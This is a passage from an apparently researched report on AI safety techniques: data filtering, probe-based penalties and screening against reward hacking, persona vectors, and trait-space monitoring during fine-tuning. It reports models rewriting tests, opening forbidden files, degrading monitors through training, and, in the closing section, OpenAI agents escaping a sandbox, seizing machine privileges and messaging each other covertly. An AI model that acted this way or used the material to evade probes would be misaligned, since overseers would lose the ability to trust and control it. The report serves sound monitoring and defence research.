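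Later work has made the missing knowledge harder to restore. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also trained the model during pretraining to predict such text badly. This delays an attacker but does not prevent relearning. With a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model's predictions as they did after filtering alone.

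### What filtering misses and what it costs

Like a probe, a filter can flag harmless material and miss harmful material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter with 98% recall and 44% precision, which removed over 8% of the training data. More than half of what such a filter flags is harmless, yet if a dataset contained a million dangerous documents, it would miss 20,000 of them. The paper also discusses an alternative, which is to confine dangerous knowledge to certain weights during training and then delete those weights. This can work even when the developer has identified only half of the harmful examples.

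Some of the knowledge that filtering removes is useful. *Deep Ignorance* found no general drop in performance, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a clear drop in the filtered domain. On tests with viral proteins, which also matter for vaccine research, the filtered model's rank correlation was 0.116 lower than the unfiltered model's. Training on the withheld data closed the gap. A developer could therefore restore the knowledge for trusted scientists, but anyone else with the weights and the data could restore it too. For a hosted model, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can access.

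*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models can still recognise a subject that was filtered out of their training data. Training these models to refuse questions about the subject worked better when the filter had removed individual tokens rather than whole documents.

The largest drawback is that developers must decide early what data to use. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100s, a leading type of AI chip, for a model far smaller than a commercial one. If a developer discovers after pretraining that the filter missed a dangerous subject, removing those documents means training the model again, and attempts to make a finished model forget are easy to reverse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that such changes require access to the training process, which a company that only uses somebody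 else's model doesn't have. Adding documents is more flexible because developers can do it near the end of pretraining, but Tice and colleagues' models still lost 2 to 4 percentage points on average across seven tests of ability.

These drawbacks are easiest to justify for misuse that depends on specialised knowledge. A model can be trained to refuse when a user wants to make a pathogen more dangerous, but anyone who has the weights can train that refusal away. If the relevant knowledge was left out of the training data, they would have to teach it to the model. Activation monitoring does not help here, because the person running the model can leave out the probes.

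Removing knowledge would do little to prevent the fake bank email or the copied delivery charges. Writing a convincing email takes the same skill whether or not the sender is lying, and an agent that couldn't read a test file or write a table of numbers would be useless as a programmer. The developer has to change what the agent tends to do with those abilities. A developer who hosts the model can train it to refuse requests for fake emails, and can also monitor the requests it receives.

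## Using probe readings as a training signal

A developer can't always repair a faulty task or find the bad examples in a dataset. If a probe detects cheating fairly well, the developer could use its readings in training as well as monitoring, reducing the reward for cheating so that the model learns to do it less. But training would also reward the model for cheating in ways the probe doesn't detect.

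### Penalties, screening and feature rewards

The simplest method is a penalty. The probe scores each attempt at a task, and the developer subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward $R$ if the score crosses a threshold:

$$R' = \begin{cases} R - \lambda & \text{if the probe flags the attempt} \\ R & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In screening, the developer discards the flagged attempts, so training neither reinforces nor discourages them directly. A feature reward is a reward for a desired internal signal, such as one that accompanies true statements. It can supplement the ordinary reward or replace it.

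The developer must also choose which model's activations to read. The probe can run on the model being trained, whose activations for the same text change as its weights change. Or the developer can keep a frozen copy from before the training, have it process what the trained model writes, and run the probe on the copy. The copy's activations depend only on the text, so training can lower the reading only by changing what the model writes. This takes extra computation, and the probe can't detect anything that the trained model computes but leaves out of its text.

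In ordinary reinforcement learning, the probe's score is a number attached to a finished attempt. If the probe reads the model being trained, the developer can instead pass gradients through the probe. The algorithm then calculates how each weight affected the score and adjusts the weights directly to lower it, which changes the model's activations even on the same text.

### What a penalty makes worthwhile

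Suppose honest work on a task receives an average reward of 0.4 and cheating receives 0.7. If the developer subtracts 0.5 whenever a probe detects cheating, a detected cheat receives 0.2.

| | Honest work | Detected cheating | Undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Screening | 0.4 | Discarded | 0.7 |
| Loophole closed | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

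If the probe's recall is $r$, cheating under the penalty earns an average of

$$0.2r + 0.7(1 - r) = 0.7 - 0.5r$$

This is less than 0.4 only if the recall is above 60%. With 90% recall, cheating earns 0.25 on average, and the model should learn to work honestly. But the one cheat in ten that the probe misses still earns 0.7, more than anything else the model can do. If the missed cheats have something in common, the algorithm will reinforce it. As these cheats become more frequent, the probe's recall falls, and once it drops below 60%, cheating again earns more than 0.4 on average.

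A larger penalty doesn't change the 0.7, and it further lowers the average reward for honest work, because the probe sometimes flags that too. With a 5% false-positive rate, a penalty of 0.5 lowers that average from 0.4 to 0.375, and a penalty of 2 lowers it to 0.3.

A penalty therefore changes which kind of cheating is rewarded, whereas closing the loophole removes the reward for all cheating that relied on it. A penalty also acts on the reading itself, so a low reading may no longer mean what it did before. This makes a penalty the kind of treatment most likely to violate Prentice's criterion.

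### A benchmark with Qwen3-4B

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared these methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They published a first version, *Steering RL Training*, in December 2025 and extended it for the machine-learning conferences ICLR and ICML in 2026.

The main environment consists of programming problems. The model earns 3 points for passing the tests and about 0.5 for code in a usable form. The prompt names the function that runs the tests, and the model can replace that function with its own version, though nobody tells it so. Before training, Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. In the December experiments, every unmonitored run found the loophole within about 100 training steps, and the trained models cheated 79% of the time.

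The December version tested penalties and screening with several monitors. One used the true labels, which the researchers had because they knew the loophole. They also made less accurate versions of it by flipping some labels at random. The other monitors were a logistic probe and a small language model acting as a judge.

With the true labels, both methods nearly eliminated cheating, and the models learned to program slightly better than models trained without the loophole. The probe was 80% accurate during training, but using it as a penalty prevented cheating in all three runs. When it was used for screening, the model learned to cheat in one of three runs. The judge's accuracy fell to about 50%, although it caught roughly 85 to 95% of cheats. Using it as a penalty gave some protection, while with screening the model learned to cheat in two of three runs. On average, screening reduced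 programming ability by 2.3 percentage points less than the penalty did.

One failed run shows the payoff problem with real numbers. The monitor was 90% accurate and the penalty was 3, so a cheat earned 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed:

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest but wrong answer earned only 0.5. Ignoring false alarms, honest work averaged more than 0.8 only on problems the model solved more than 10% of the time. On harder problems, cheating still earned more reward, even though the monitor was accurate and its errors were random.

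The same version tested inoculation prompting. Once the inoculation prompt was removed, some models rarely cheated and others cheated nearly all the time. The prompt that best prevented cheating also reduced programming ability the most. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise found that inoculation reduced cheating in a 7-billion-parameter model but hurt its honest performance more than penalties did. Those penalties relied on known cheating labels, which developers seldom have. Removing the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data kept cheating near zero throughout later reinforcement learning and preserved honest performance.

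### Less favourable results with a more realistic probe

The November 2026 version is much less encouraging about penalties. Wong and colleagues ran every experiment ten times and trained the probe on data from outside the environment, as a developer would have to do before seeing the cheat. Most runs with a simple penalty from either the probe or a judge still ended in cheating. Models trained with the probe finished slightly worse at programming than they started.

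The probe's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well the penalty would work. Simulated monitors that made random errors and were 70% or 90% accurate worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A model can't learn to exploit random errors, but it can learn to exploit the mistakes that a real monitor makes repeatedly. In the probe runs, cheating first increased among answers that the original probe would have missed. Later, the trained model's activations also began to produce lower readings than the original model's did for the same answers.

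The difference from December probably comes from the probe's training data, since the earlier probe was trained on cheats from the same environment. To test this, Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on cheats from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with a penalty from this probe, none ended in cheating and the readings stayed reliable. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven runs with the training data in a different order, but in those runs the readings fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who looked only at the cheating rate would not have noticed that the probe was becoming less useful as a monitor.

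With a weak penalty, the model still learned to cheat. Stronger and more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating. They also tended to shift the probe's readings more, though this relationship was much weaker. In the harshest setting, with a doubled penalty proportional to the probe's score, the model ended up giving almost no correct answers in 40% of runs.

Screening with the probe did not shift the readings. Models could still learn cheats that the probe had never been able to detect, so screening was better at protecting the monitor than at preventing cheating. Screening gave no advantage when the monitor was a judge.

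Using easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. Every unmonitored run on the hardest set of problems learned to cheat, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set, where cheating also began about 70 steps later. The loophole was still open, but the model could get more reward by solving easier problems honestly.

The researchers then applied what they had learned to two other environments. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, the ICLR version, had introduced the first, in which the model answers medical questions from patients who suggest a diagnosis. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, but agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion earns 0.5. In the second, the model writes short biographies and can raise its score by adding many facts, some of them invented. The researchers lowered the monitors' thresholds, trained the models on easier problems,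 used a stronger judge, and replaced the probe's penalty with screening.

| Environment and monitor | Cheating with a simple penalty | Cheating with the improved method |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | 22.4 points lower |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points lower |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | 9 points lower |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | 86.2 points lower |

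Both improved methods brought the medical model back to the level of one trained without the loophole. The biography probe did poorly because it caught only about 30% of the fabrications that emerged during training, compared with 68% on its own training data. Screening and easier problems made the biography result slightly worse, so the recommendations don't suit every case.

The ICML abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* claimed that better designs cut reward hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The November version says only that some interventions returned reward hacking to its level before training. It adds that no method fully removed cheating without some loss of performance, and that monitoring is "not a substitute for careful environment design".

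### When honest work is too rare to compete

Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives more direct evidence that cheating depends on how often honest work earns a reward. They released the study in April 2026 as *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*. Like Wong and colleagues, they trained small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests.

Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B both went through three phases. In roughly the first ten steps, they often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their programs failed the new tests too. They then mostly attempted honest solutions for about 15 steps. These seldom passed because the problems were hard, and the models returned to rewriting the tests, this time in ways that always gave a pass. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

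Wu and Tang tested whether the models returned to cheating because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. They limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and cheating returned sooner when the limit was lower. With easier problems and no limit, Phi-4-mini never went back to cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer of the problems, did.

They then tried a penalty based on the models' activations. From 60 pairs of sentences about matters other than programming, they found a direction that separated taking shortcuts from doing a task properly. Each attempt received a score $z$ for how far it lay along this direction compared with other attempts in its group. In the more successful version, an attempt with a score above the group's average had its reward multiplied by a factor:

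$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, as in the main experiments, the reward for a successful attempt with $z = 1$ falls from 3.5 to about −1.6. The reward for an honest solution with the same score would fall by the same amount.

Wu and Tang also trained models without access to the tests, so their results can be used to compare the penalty with closing the loophole. They measured cheating when the models could rewrite the tests, and correct solutions when the tests were locked.

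| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Phi-4-mini: correct | Llama: cheating | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole open, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Loophole open, penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Loophole open, penalty from activations | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Loophole closed, no penalty | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The activation-based penalty removed most of the cheating and did somewhat better than the judge. Closing the loophole worked far better than either, and models trained that way rarely cheated even when they could rewrite the tests. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to tests is generally simpler than intervening in a model's activations. They chose this loophole because it makes cheating easy to identify, and the penalty would be more useful for a loophole that nobody knew how to close.

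They report reading the score used for the penalty at the last token of the prompt. In standard GRPO, all the attempts in a group share a prompt, so every attempt would have the same score at that token and the penalty would not favour one over another. The actual method presumably differed from this description in some detail.

### Rewarding a probe for correct answers

A Stanford student project from June 2026 shows that the same probe can perform differently as a predictor of correct answers and as a training reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The training signal was the verdict of a program that can check every answer exactly. They then fitted a probe to predict from the model's activations whether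 its answer would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.98.

Using the probe to pick one of the model's 16 answers to each puzzle raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. A model three times the size gained 8.6 percentage points in the same way. But steering the smaller model along the probe's direction didn't make it more accurate. Depending on the steering strength, accuracy was between 7 points lower and 2 points higher than with steering in a random direction.

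Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's score the entire reward. In one run, which started from the model already trained with the checker, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 updates, while accuracy fell 25 points, from 57% to 32%. On a separate test that counted only the model's first answer, accuracy fell 31 points. In the other run, which started from an earlier version of the model, first-answer accuracy fell 22 points, from 29% to 7%. In both runs, the model learned to write solutions that resembled correct ones but contained bad arithmetic.

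The probe read a reference copy of the model, but the students replaced that copy with the latest version every round, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the copy had stayed frozen. A frozen copy might not have helped much, since the fault was visible in the text the model wrote.

In two safer designs, the probe couldn't override the checker. The first multiplied the checker's score by the probe's score to get the reward. The checker gave a wrong answer at most 0.1, so even a perfect probe score couldn't earn it a high reward. In the second, the probe selected four of every eight attempts for training and the checker graded them. Neither design caused a collapse, and accuracy was slightly higher than with the checker alone, by 2.8 points in the first design and 1.5 in the second. These gains weren't significant in the students' more cautious analysis. Both designs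 also need an exact checker, and a developer who has one has less reason to use a probe in training.

The students also report that steering along the probe's direction began to affect accuracy after they had used the probe's readings as a reward. At one steering strength, the model scored 8 points higher than with a random direction, but at a higher strength it scored 5 points lower. Each test had only about 100 puzzles, so this is weak evidence that training caused the direction to influence accuracy.

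### Goodfire's work on invented facts

For many tasks, no exact checker exists or using one costs too much. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, from February 2026, uses probes for one such task, reducing invented facts in long answers. Checking each claim with a language model and a web search is slow, so Goodfire did this once to collect labels, then trained probes to find claims, judge whether they were true, and grade the model's attempts to correct or withdraw the false ones. These grades were the reward for training Gemma-3-12B, and all the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the model.

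The training took about 360 steps and cost roughly $2,500. Goodfire estimates that the same money would have paid for three to five steps with the language model and web search. The trained model, working with the probes, produced 58% fewer false claims than the original, with no loss on standard benchmarks.

Only about 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model making fewer false claims by itself. Inserting corrections into the answer removed another 12.5 points directly and 35 indirectly, by keeping later sentences from building on earlier mistakes. The original model achieved about half the total reduction with the same monitoring and corrections but without the new training. Most of the benefit therefore depends on leaving the probes switched on.

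The probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations, so they could still be used as monitors after this training. Goodfire concludes that, in its setup, changing the model's behaviour was far easier than changing how it represents the relevant facts.

### Goodfire's work on cheating

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) applied the approach to cheating. An agent, Qwen3.5-9B, played a version of Countdown in which the prompt gave a range containing the target number. A file that the agent had been told not to open contained the exact target. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so an agent that noticed this could solve every puzzle without the file.

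With the ordinary reward, the share of attempts in which the agent opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a score based on activations from the reward reduced that share almost to zero, and honest solutions rose to between 96 and 98%. Discarding every attempt that opened the file worked in only one run out of three. As in the December version of the Qwen3-4B benchmark, removing the known cheats didn't always stop the model from learning to cheat.

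The habits carried over to chess puzzles that the agents had never trained on, which came with a similar forbidden file. The agent trained with the ordinary reward opened the file 99% of the time, compared with 30% before any training. The agents trained with the penalty opened it at most 0.4% of the time. Nothing penalised the agents in the chess test, so this is good evidence that the penalty had changed their tendency to cheat as well as blocking individual cheats.

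But honest work earned unusually high reward in this environment. An agent that had learned the pattern could solve nearly every task, whereas models in the two programming studies were given many problems they could almost never solve. The rewards therefore made the penalty more likely to work than it would be on difficult tasks.

Fel and colleagues also measured whether the original probe still worked after training. When gradients passed through the probe, its accuracy at recognising forbidden actions fell from 98% to 57% (chance is 50%). With the other methods, it stayed between 87 and 90%. New linear probes fitted to the trained models reached 97 to 98% in every case, so the models still encoded this information. The test used attempts written by the original model, so it doesn't show how well the old probe would recognise any new kinds of cheating the trained models might produce.

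The cheating experiment doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the frozen reader was also a different, larger model. A second experiment, on harmful requests, gives a better comparison. It used the internal score as the reward, plus a penalty to keep the model close to a reference model.

| Training of Mistral-7B | Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | Safe requests answered | Original probe's AUROC |
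|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Gradients passed through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Reward read from the model in training | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Reward read from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

Whether gradients passed through the probe mattered much more here than whether the reader was frozen. However, the two reward methods made the model refuse a fifth of safe requests, the most the researchers allowed when choosing a version to report. With longer training, the model began to answer with repeated refusals or long moral lectures, which received low harmfulness scores. The results also come from a single run of each setting.

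Goodfire has a commercial interest in these findings. Booth's TIME article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that the company rents its interpretability tools to AI developers and was valued at $1.25 billion in February. The article also discloses that Goodfire's investors include Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, owns TIME. The models in the November work were about 1/300th the size of leading systems. Thomas Fel told Booth that larger models should represent concepts more cleanly, but nobody has yet shown publicly that the method works on the tasks that leading developers use.

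### The dispute over training on detectors

According to Booth, some researchers treat training on internal signals as taboo because they may lose their ability to monitor the model. A probe that was not used in training provides independent evidence about what the training produced, and rewarding the model for low readings ends that independence. If training also changes the model's activations more widely, it could make other tools that read them less reliable.

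Training against a model's written reasoning carries the same danger. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising signs of cheating in a model's chain of thought could lead the model to keep cheating but reveal less of it in its reasoning.

Supporters of training on probes reply that the danger depends on how the developer does it. If the probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model, training gains nothing by changing the activations of the model being trained. Screening out responses that the probe flags rewards the model less for evading detection than penalising those responses does. The developer can also keep some probes out of training and use them to check the result.

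The evidence partly supports each of these precautions. Freezing the reader protects the reading from changes in the model's weights, but the model can still learn to write text that scores well and helps no one, as happened with the moral lectures. In the Qwen3-4B benchmark, screening left the probe's readings intact but did not reliably stop the cheating.

Held-out detectors are useful only to the extent that they don't share the weaknesses of the detector used in training. In three of the Qwen3-4B runs, the accuracy of the judge that supplied the penalty fell by 43 points. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30 to 34 points on the same models' answers. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better. Probes can share weaknesses too. In the experiments on harmful requests, passing gradients through a probe at layer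 19 also made the original probes at other layers less accurate, from about layer 6 upwards. Newly fitted probes recovered most of the accuracy, but fitting them requires labelled examples.

The risk is easiest to justify in tasks like Goodfire's fact-checking, where the developer cannot afford to grade every answer and so has no simple loophole to close. For the delivery-charge agent, hidden tests would be enough without a probe. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer both repairing the environment and penalising cheats when training a coding model. The developer graded each program in a separate environment, so that the model could not carry changes into the grader, and removed files that might expose the reference solution. A language model then examined the programs that passed, and any cheat it found earned zero.

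## Using probe readings to find and repair causes in training

A probe can help a developer repair training even if its readings never enter the reward. The developer uses the probe's alarms to find which tasks or examples led to the misbehaviour, then changes them and trains the model again. Health officials used blood lead tests in a similar way, to trace a source of exposure and check that removing it had worked. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misalignment at successive steps of reinforcement learning. It uses the trend to investigate how training contributes to the behaviour and to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

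### Tracing alarms to a faulty task

Suppose the delivery-charge agent trains on 100 kinds of task and attempts each kind 100 times. It cheats only on odd-sized parcels, in 74 of the 100 attempts. A probe with 60% recall and a 2% false-positive rate flags about 44 of these cheats and about 198 honest attempts at other tasks, so more than four in five of its flags are false.

The alarms become much more useful when the developer groups them by task. Other kinds of task average two alarms each, while odd-sized parcels have about 45. The developer can also estimate how often the agent really cheats on them. If $q$ is the share of attempts flagged, $r$ the recall, $f$ the false-positive rate and $p$ the rate of cheating, then

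$$q = p\,r + (1 - p)\,f \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

With $q$ = 0.45, the estimate is 0.43 divided by 0.58, or 74%. A probe too inaccurate to establish misbehaviour in any single attempt can therefore still help identify the right task.

The estimate assumes that the probe makes errors at the same rate on every kind of task. If honest work on odd-sized parcels involves long tables of numbers, and those tables set off the probe, all 45 alarms could be false. Someone therefore has to read some flagged attempts before changing anything, and should read some unflagged ones too, because a cheat that the probe can't detect produces no cluster of alarms.

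A cluster shows which tasks the agent cheats on, but it may have learned to cheat on different ones. For example, it might have learned on easy tasks with readable test files, and now cheat mainly on odd-sized parcels because those are hard. To find out, the developer can train three copies from the same starting point: one with the parcel tasks repaired, one with the original tasks, and one with an equal number of unrelated tasks repaired instead. If only the first copy stops cheating, the parcel tasks were the cause.

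The developer also has to decide where to restart training. In the experiments by Beigi and colleagues, a model that had already learned to cheat kept its knowledge of the loopholes after the repair and relapsed quickly when a faulty reward returned. Restarting from a version saved before the cheating began should avoid this, so it is useful to know when the cheating began.

Finally, the developer checks the retrained model with behavioural tests and with a second probe that played no part in the repair. The original probe's readings are biased if the developer used them to choose between repairs. Suppose a developer tries 20 repairs that all fail, leaving the true flag rate at 5%, and measures each on 1,000 attempts. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will typically show a flag rate of about 3.7%, which looks like a reduction of a quarter. Testing the chosen repair on fresh attempts would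 expose this error, but the developer needs the behavioural tests and the second probe to catch a repair that merely moved the cheating to where the original probe can't detect it.

### Scoring training data with persona vectors

By the time an alarm goes off, the model has already learned something bad. Developers can instead try to find the harmful examples before training on them, using persona vectors, a technique Anthropic introduced in 2025.

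A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure uses the description to generate one group of responses that show the trait and another that don't, and the vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations. This is the same calculation as the difference-in-means probe, but developers don't have to collect labelled examples by hand. They can monitor a trait by measuring activations along its vector, or suppress it by steering activations in the opposite direction.

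The same measurement can be applied to training data. Let $y_i$ be the answer that the dataset gives to prompt number $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the answer that the model would have given by itself, and $a(\cdot)$ the average activation over an answer. For a persona vector $v$, a simple forecast of how training will move the model is

$$\text{expected shift} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(y_i) - a(\hat{y}_i)\big]\cdot v$$

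If the model's own answers average 1 along the sycophancy vector and the dataset's answers average 4, training on the dataset will probably make the model more sycophantic. The developer can also rank the examples by the difference between the two answers and inspect the highest first. The dataset's answer alone is not enough for this ranking, because some prompts lead any model to flatter, and training on an example changes the model little if it would have given the same answer anyway.

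A developer can also steer the model during training, which works much like inoculation prompting. The developer pushes the activations towards sycophancy so that the model has less of the trait to learn, then removes the push after training. The bad examples stay in the dataset, so this method suits a developer who can't identify them or who needs the model to learn something else from them.

Ranking examples one at a time can miss harm that arises only when they are combined. The 90 answers that led GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's identity were individually harmless, so a filter that scored each one separately might well have let them all through.

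### Watching for misalignment during fine-tuning

A developer who can't confirm that a dataset is safe before training can still monitor how the model changes during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to detect emergent misalignment in saved versions of a model without running a full set of test questions on each one.

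They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that expressed it and five that opposed it, combined them with 30 questions, and took the difference in means. They did this once, on the model as it was before fine-tuning. Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations, and measured how far the average had moved in each direction:

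$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$, $\bar{h}^{(0)}$ is the average activation before fine-tuning, and $\bar{h}^{(k)}$ is the average at saved version $k$. This gives seven numbers for each version. The researchers used a random forest, a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate from these numbers how often the language model would give misaligned answers. They called a version dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

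The monitor was calibrated on four datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice, then tested on three others, including risky financial advice. The test covered 468 saved versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 217 of those versions were dangerous. The monitor missed four dangerous versions and wrongly flagged five safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.989.

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous versions missed | Safe versions flagged |
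|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits, linear method | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| One persona vector for "evil", linear method | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The monitor's advantage over the persona vector depends on how the random forest combines the seven traits. A linear method using the same traits missed more dangerous versions than the single vector did (second row). The choice of traits also matters, since the same kind of random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous versions when it used seven irrelevant traits, such as humour and formality.

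Nghiem and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to isolating a cause. They paired each question in a set about extreme sports with a dangerous answer and a safe one, then trained copies of each model on the same questions with either the dangerous answers or the safe ones. The dangerous answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4 to 26.4%, compared with at most 0.46% for the safe ones. But the safe answers also changed the activations a good deal. In one model, the change was 72% as large as with the dangerous answers, though the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. A developer who treats any large change in activations as a sign of trouble will therefore raise many false alarms.

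In a small exploratory experiment, an experimenter fine-tuned two Llama models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, on medical advice in which different shares of the examples were bad. When 5% of the examples were bad, the activations moved 28% as far as they did when all of them were. Language models judging the answers detected no misalignment until the share reached 50%, even with test questions optimised to bring it out.

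This fits the early rise that Wang and colleagues saw in the toxic persona feature, and here too the gap may partly reflect weak behavioural tests. The early movement is a reason to inspect the dataset, but it doesn't establish that a model trained on 5% bad advice will harm anyone. The experimenter also had a small budget and tested only one kind of bad data.

Trait-space monitoring also gave little advance warning. In the 24 dangerous test runs, the alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four runs, at the same saved version as the crossing in 16, and afterwards in four. A developer can still use the alarm to decide roughly where to restart. It is less useful for choosing which examples to remove, because in a shuffled dataset the batch just before the alarm is no worse than the earlier ones. The researchers note that the monitor detects the onset of misalignment without identifying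 its mechanism.

The monitor also needs careful calibration. When the researchers left all the harmful-advice datasets out of the calibration data, it missed 7.6% of dangerous versions. When they also left out the extreme sports data, it missed 68%, so calibration seems to require some examples of models going wrong. The random forest missed every dangerous version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model at first, and 16.4% after the researchers recalibrated it on that model. When a model was already misaligned at the start of fine-tuning, recalibration did not restore reliable results. All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the method would detect behaviour learned from a faulty reward.

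### Signals of reward hacking while a model writes

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Falcon models on reward-hacking examples, which exploit a scoring rule, for instance by stuffing an answer with keywords. They trained other copies on ordinary instructions or on mixtures with 5, 10, 50 or 90% reward-hacking examples.

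Their monitor reads the last four layers. It converts each activation into sparse autoencoder features, gives every token a probability of reward hacking, and averages these over the answer or the written reasoning. The researchers trained it only on the two extremes, so every mixture was new to it. They then compared its verdicts with those of GPT-4o, which read the answers. They used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $r$:

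$$F_1 = \frac{2\,P\,r}{P + r}$$

On the mixtures, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. GPT-4o can be wrong too, so this measures agreement between two monitors.

The average score rose with the share of reward-hacking examples in the training data, which is a more useful result for repairing training. The rise was fairly steady in Llama and Falcon but levelled off in Qwen. The score is thus a rough measure of how much bad data a model has been exposed to. A developer comparing two versions of a model could use it to decide which one's training data to examine first.

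The monitor learned to distinguish two fine-tuned models, so part of the rise in its score may come from the traces of narrow fine-tuning that Minder and colleagues described.

Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that the signals often appear early enough to act on before the answer is complete. But the timing varied by model. In Llama the score was high at the start of the reasoning and then fell, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. The monitor classified each passage by its average score over the whole passage, so the study didn't test whether a developer could stop a bad answer halfway through.

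Asking for written reasoning raised the probe scores of some Llama and Falcon models trained on 5 or 10% reward-hacking data, but not of models trained only on ordinary instructions. Written reasoning might therefore help developers find a slightly contaminated model that looks fine when it answers directly.

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

The largest public example of tracing misbehaviour back to training followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find solutions to the test. OpenAI's technical report the following month described several habits that had grown during the models' training.

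An agent cheated on a training task that required it to recreate a software library it could query but not read. It found a flaw that let it write files where the library was stored, used the flaw to access the original program, and submitted an exact copy. The copy earned a positive reward, which reinforced the method. OpenAI found that cheating of this general kind increased over the training runs that led to the incident, mostly in milder forms such as finding answers on public websites.

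Another was searching the surrounding computer system for ways past an obstacle. One task told an agent to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had excessive privileges, gave itself full control of the machine, and changed the time, which again earned it a reward. An agent that reported the task as broken would presumably have earned nothing, so the flaw in the task made breaking the rules the only way to earn a reward.

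Agents had also learned to leave each other messages through channels that OpenAI had not provided for that purpose. OpenAI thinks this began with training on an approved collaboration tool, which taught models that working with other agents is useful. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed fairly constant, so a developer who only counted flags would have missed a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as those passing on data the agents weren't meant to share.

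Impossible tasks made all this worse. The cybersecurity test had 898 problems, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the problems, but 93% of those the agents discussed on their improvised message board. This resembles the results of Wu and Tang, whose models returned to cheating when honest solutions earned too little reward.

OpenAI found the habits by searching the chains of thought, actions and outputs in millions of past episodes, not by running activation probes. Reading the text was enough because the models wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. The evidence that training reinforced the habits is strong for individual episodes, where OpenAI could see both the cheat and the reward. It is weaker for the overall rise, because OpenAI reports trends within its runs but no comparison run with repaired tasks.

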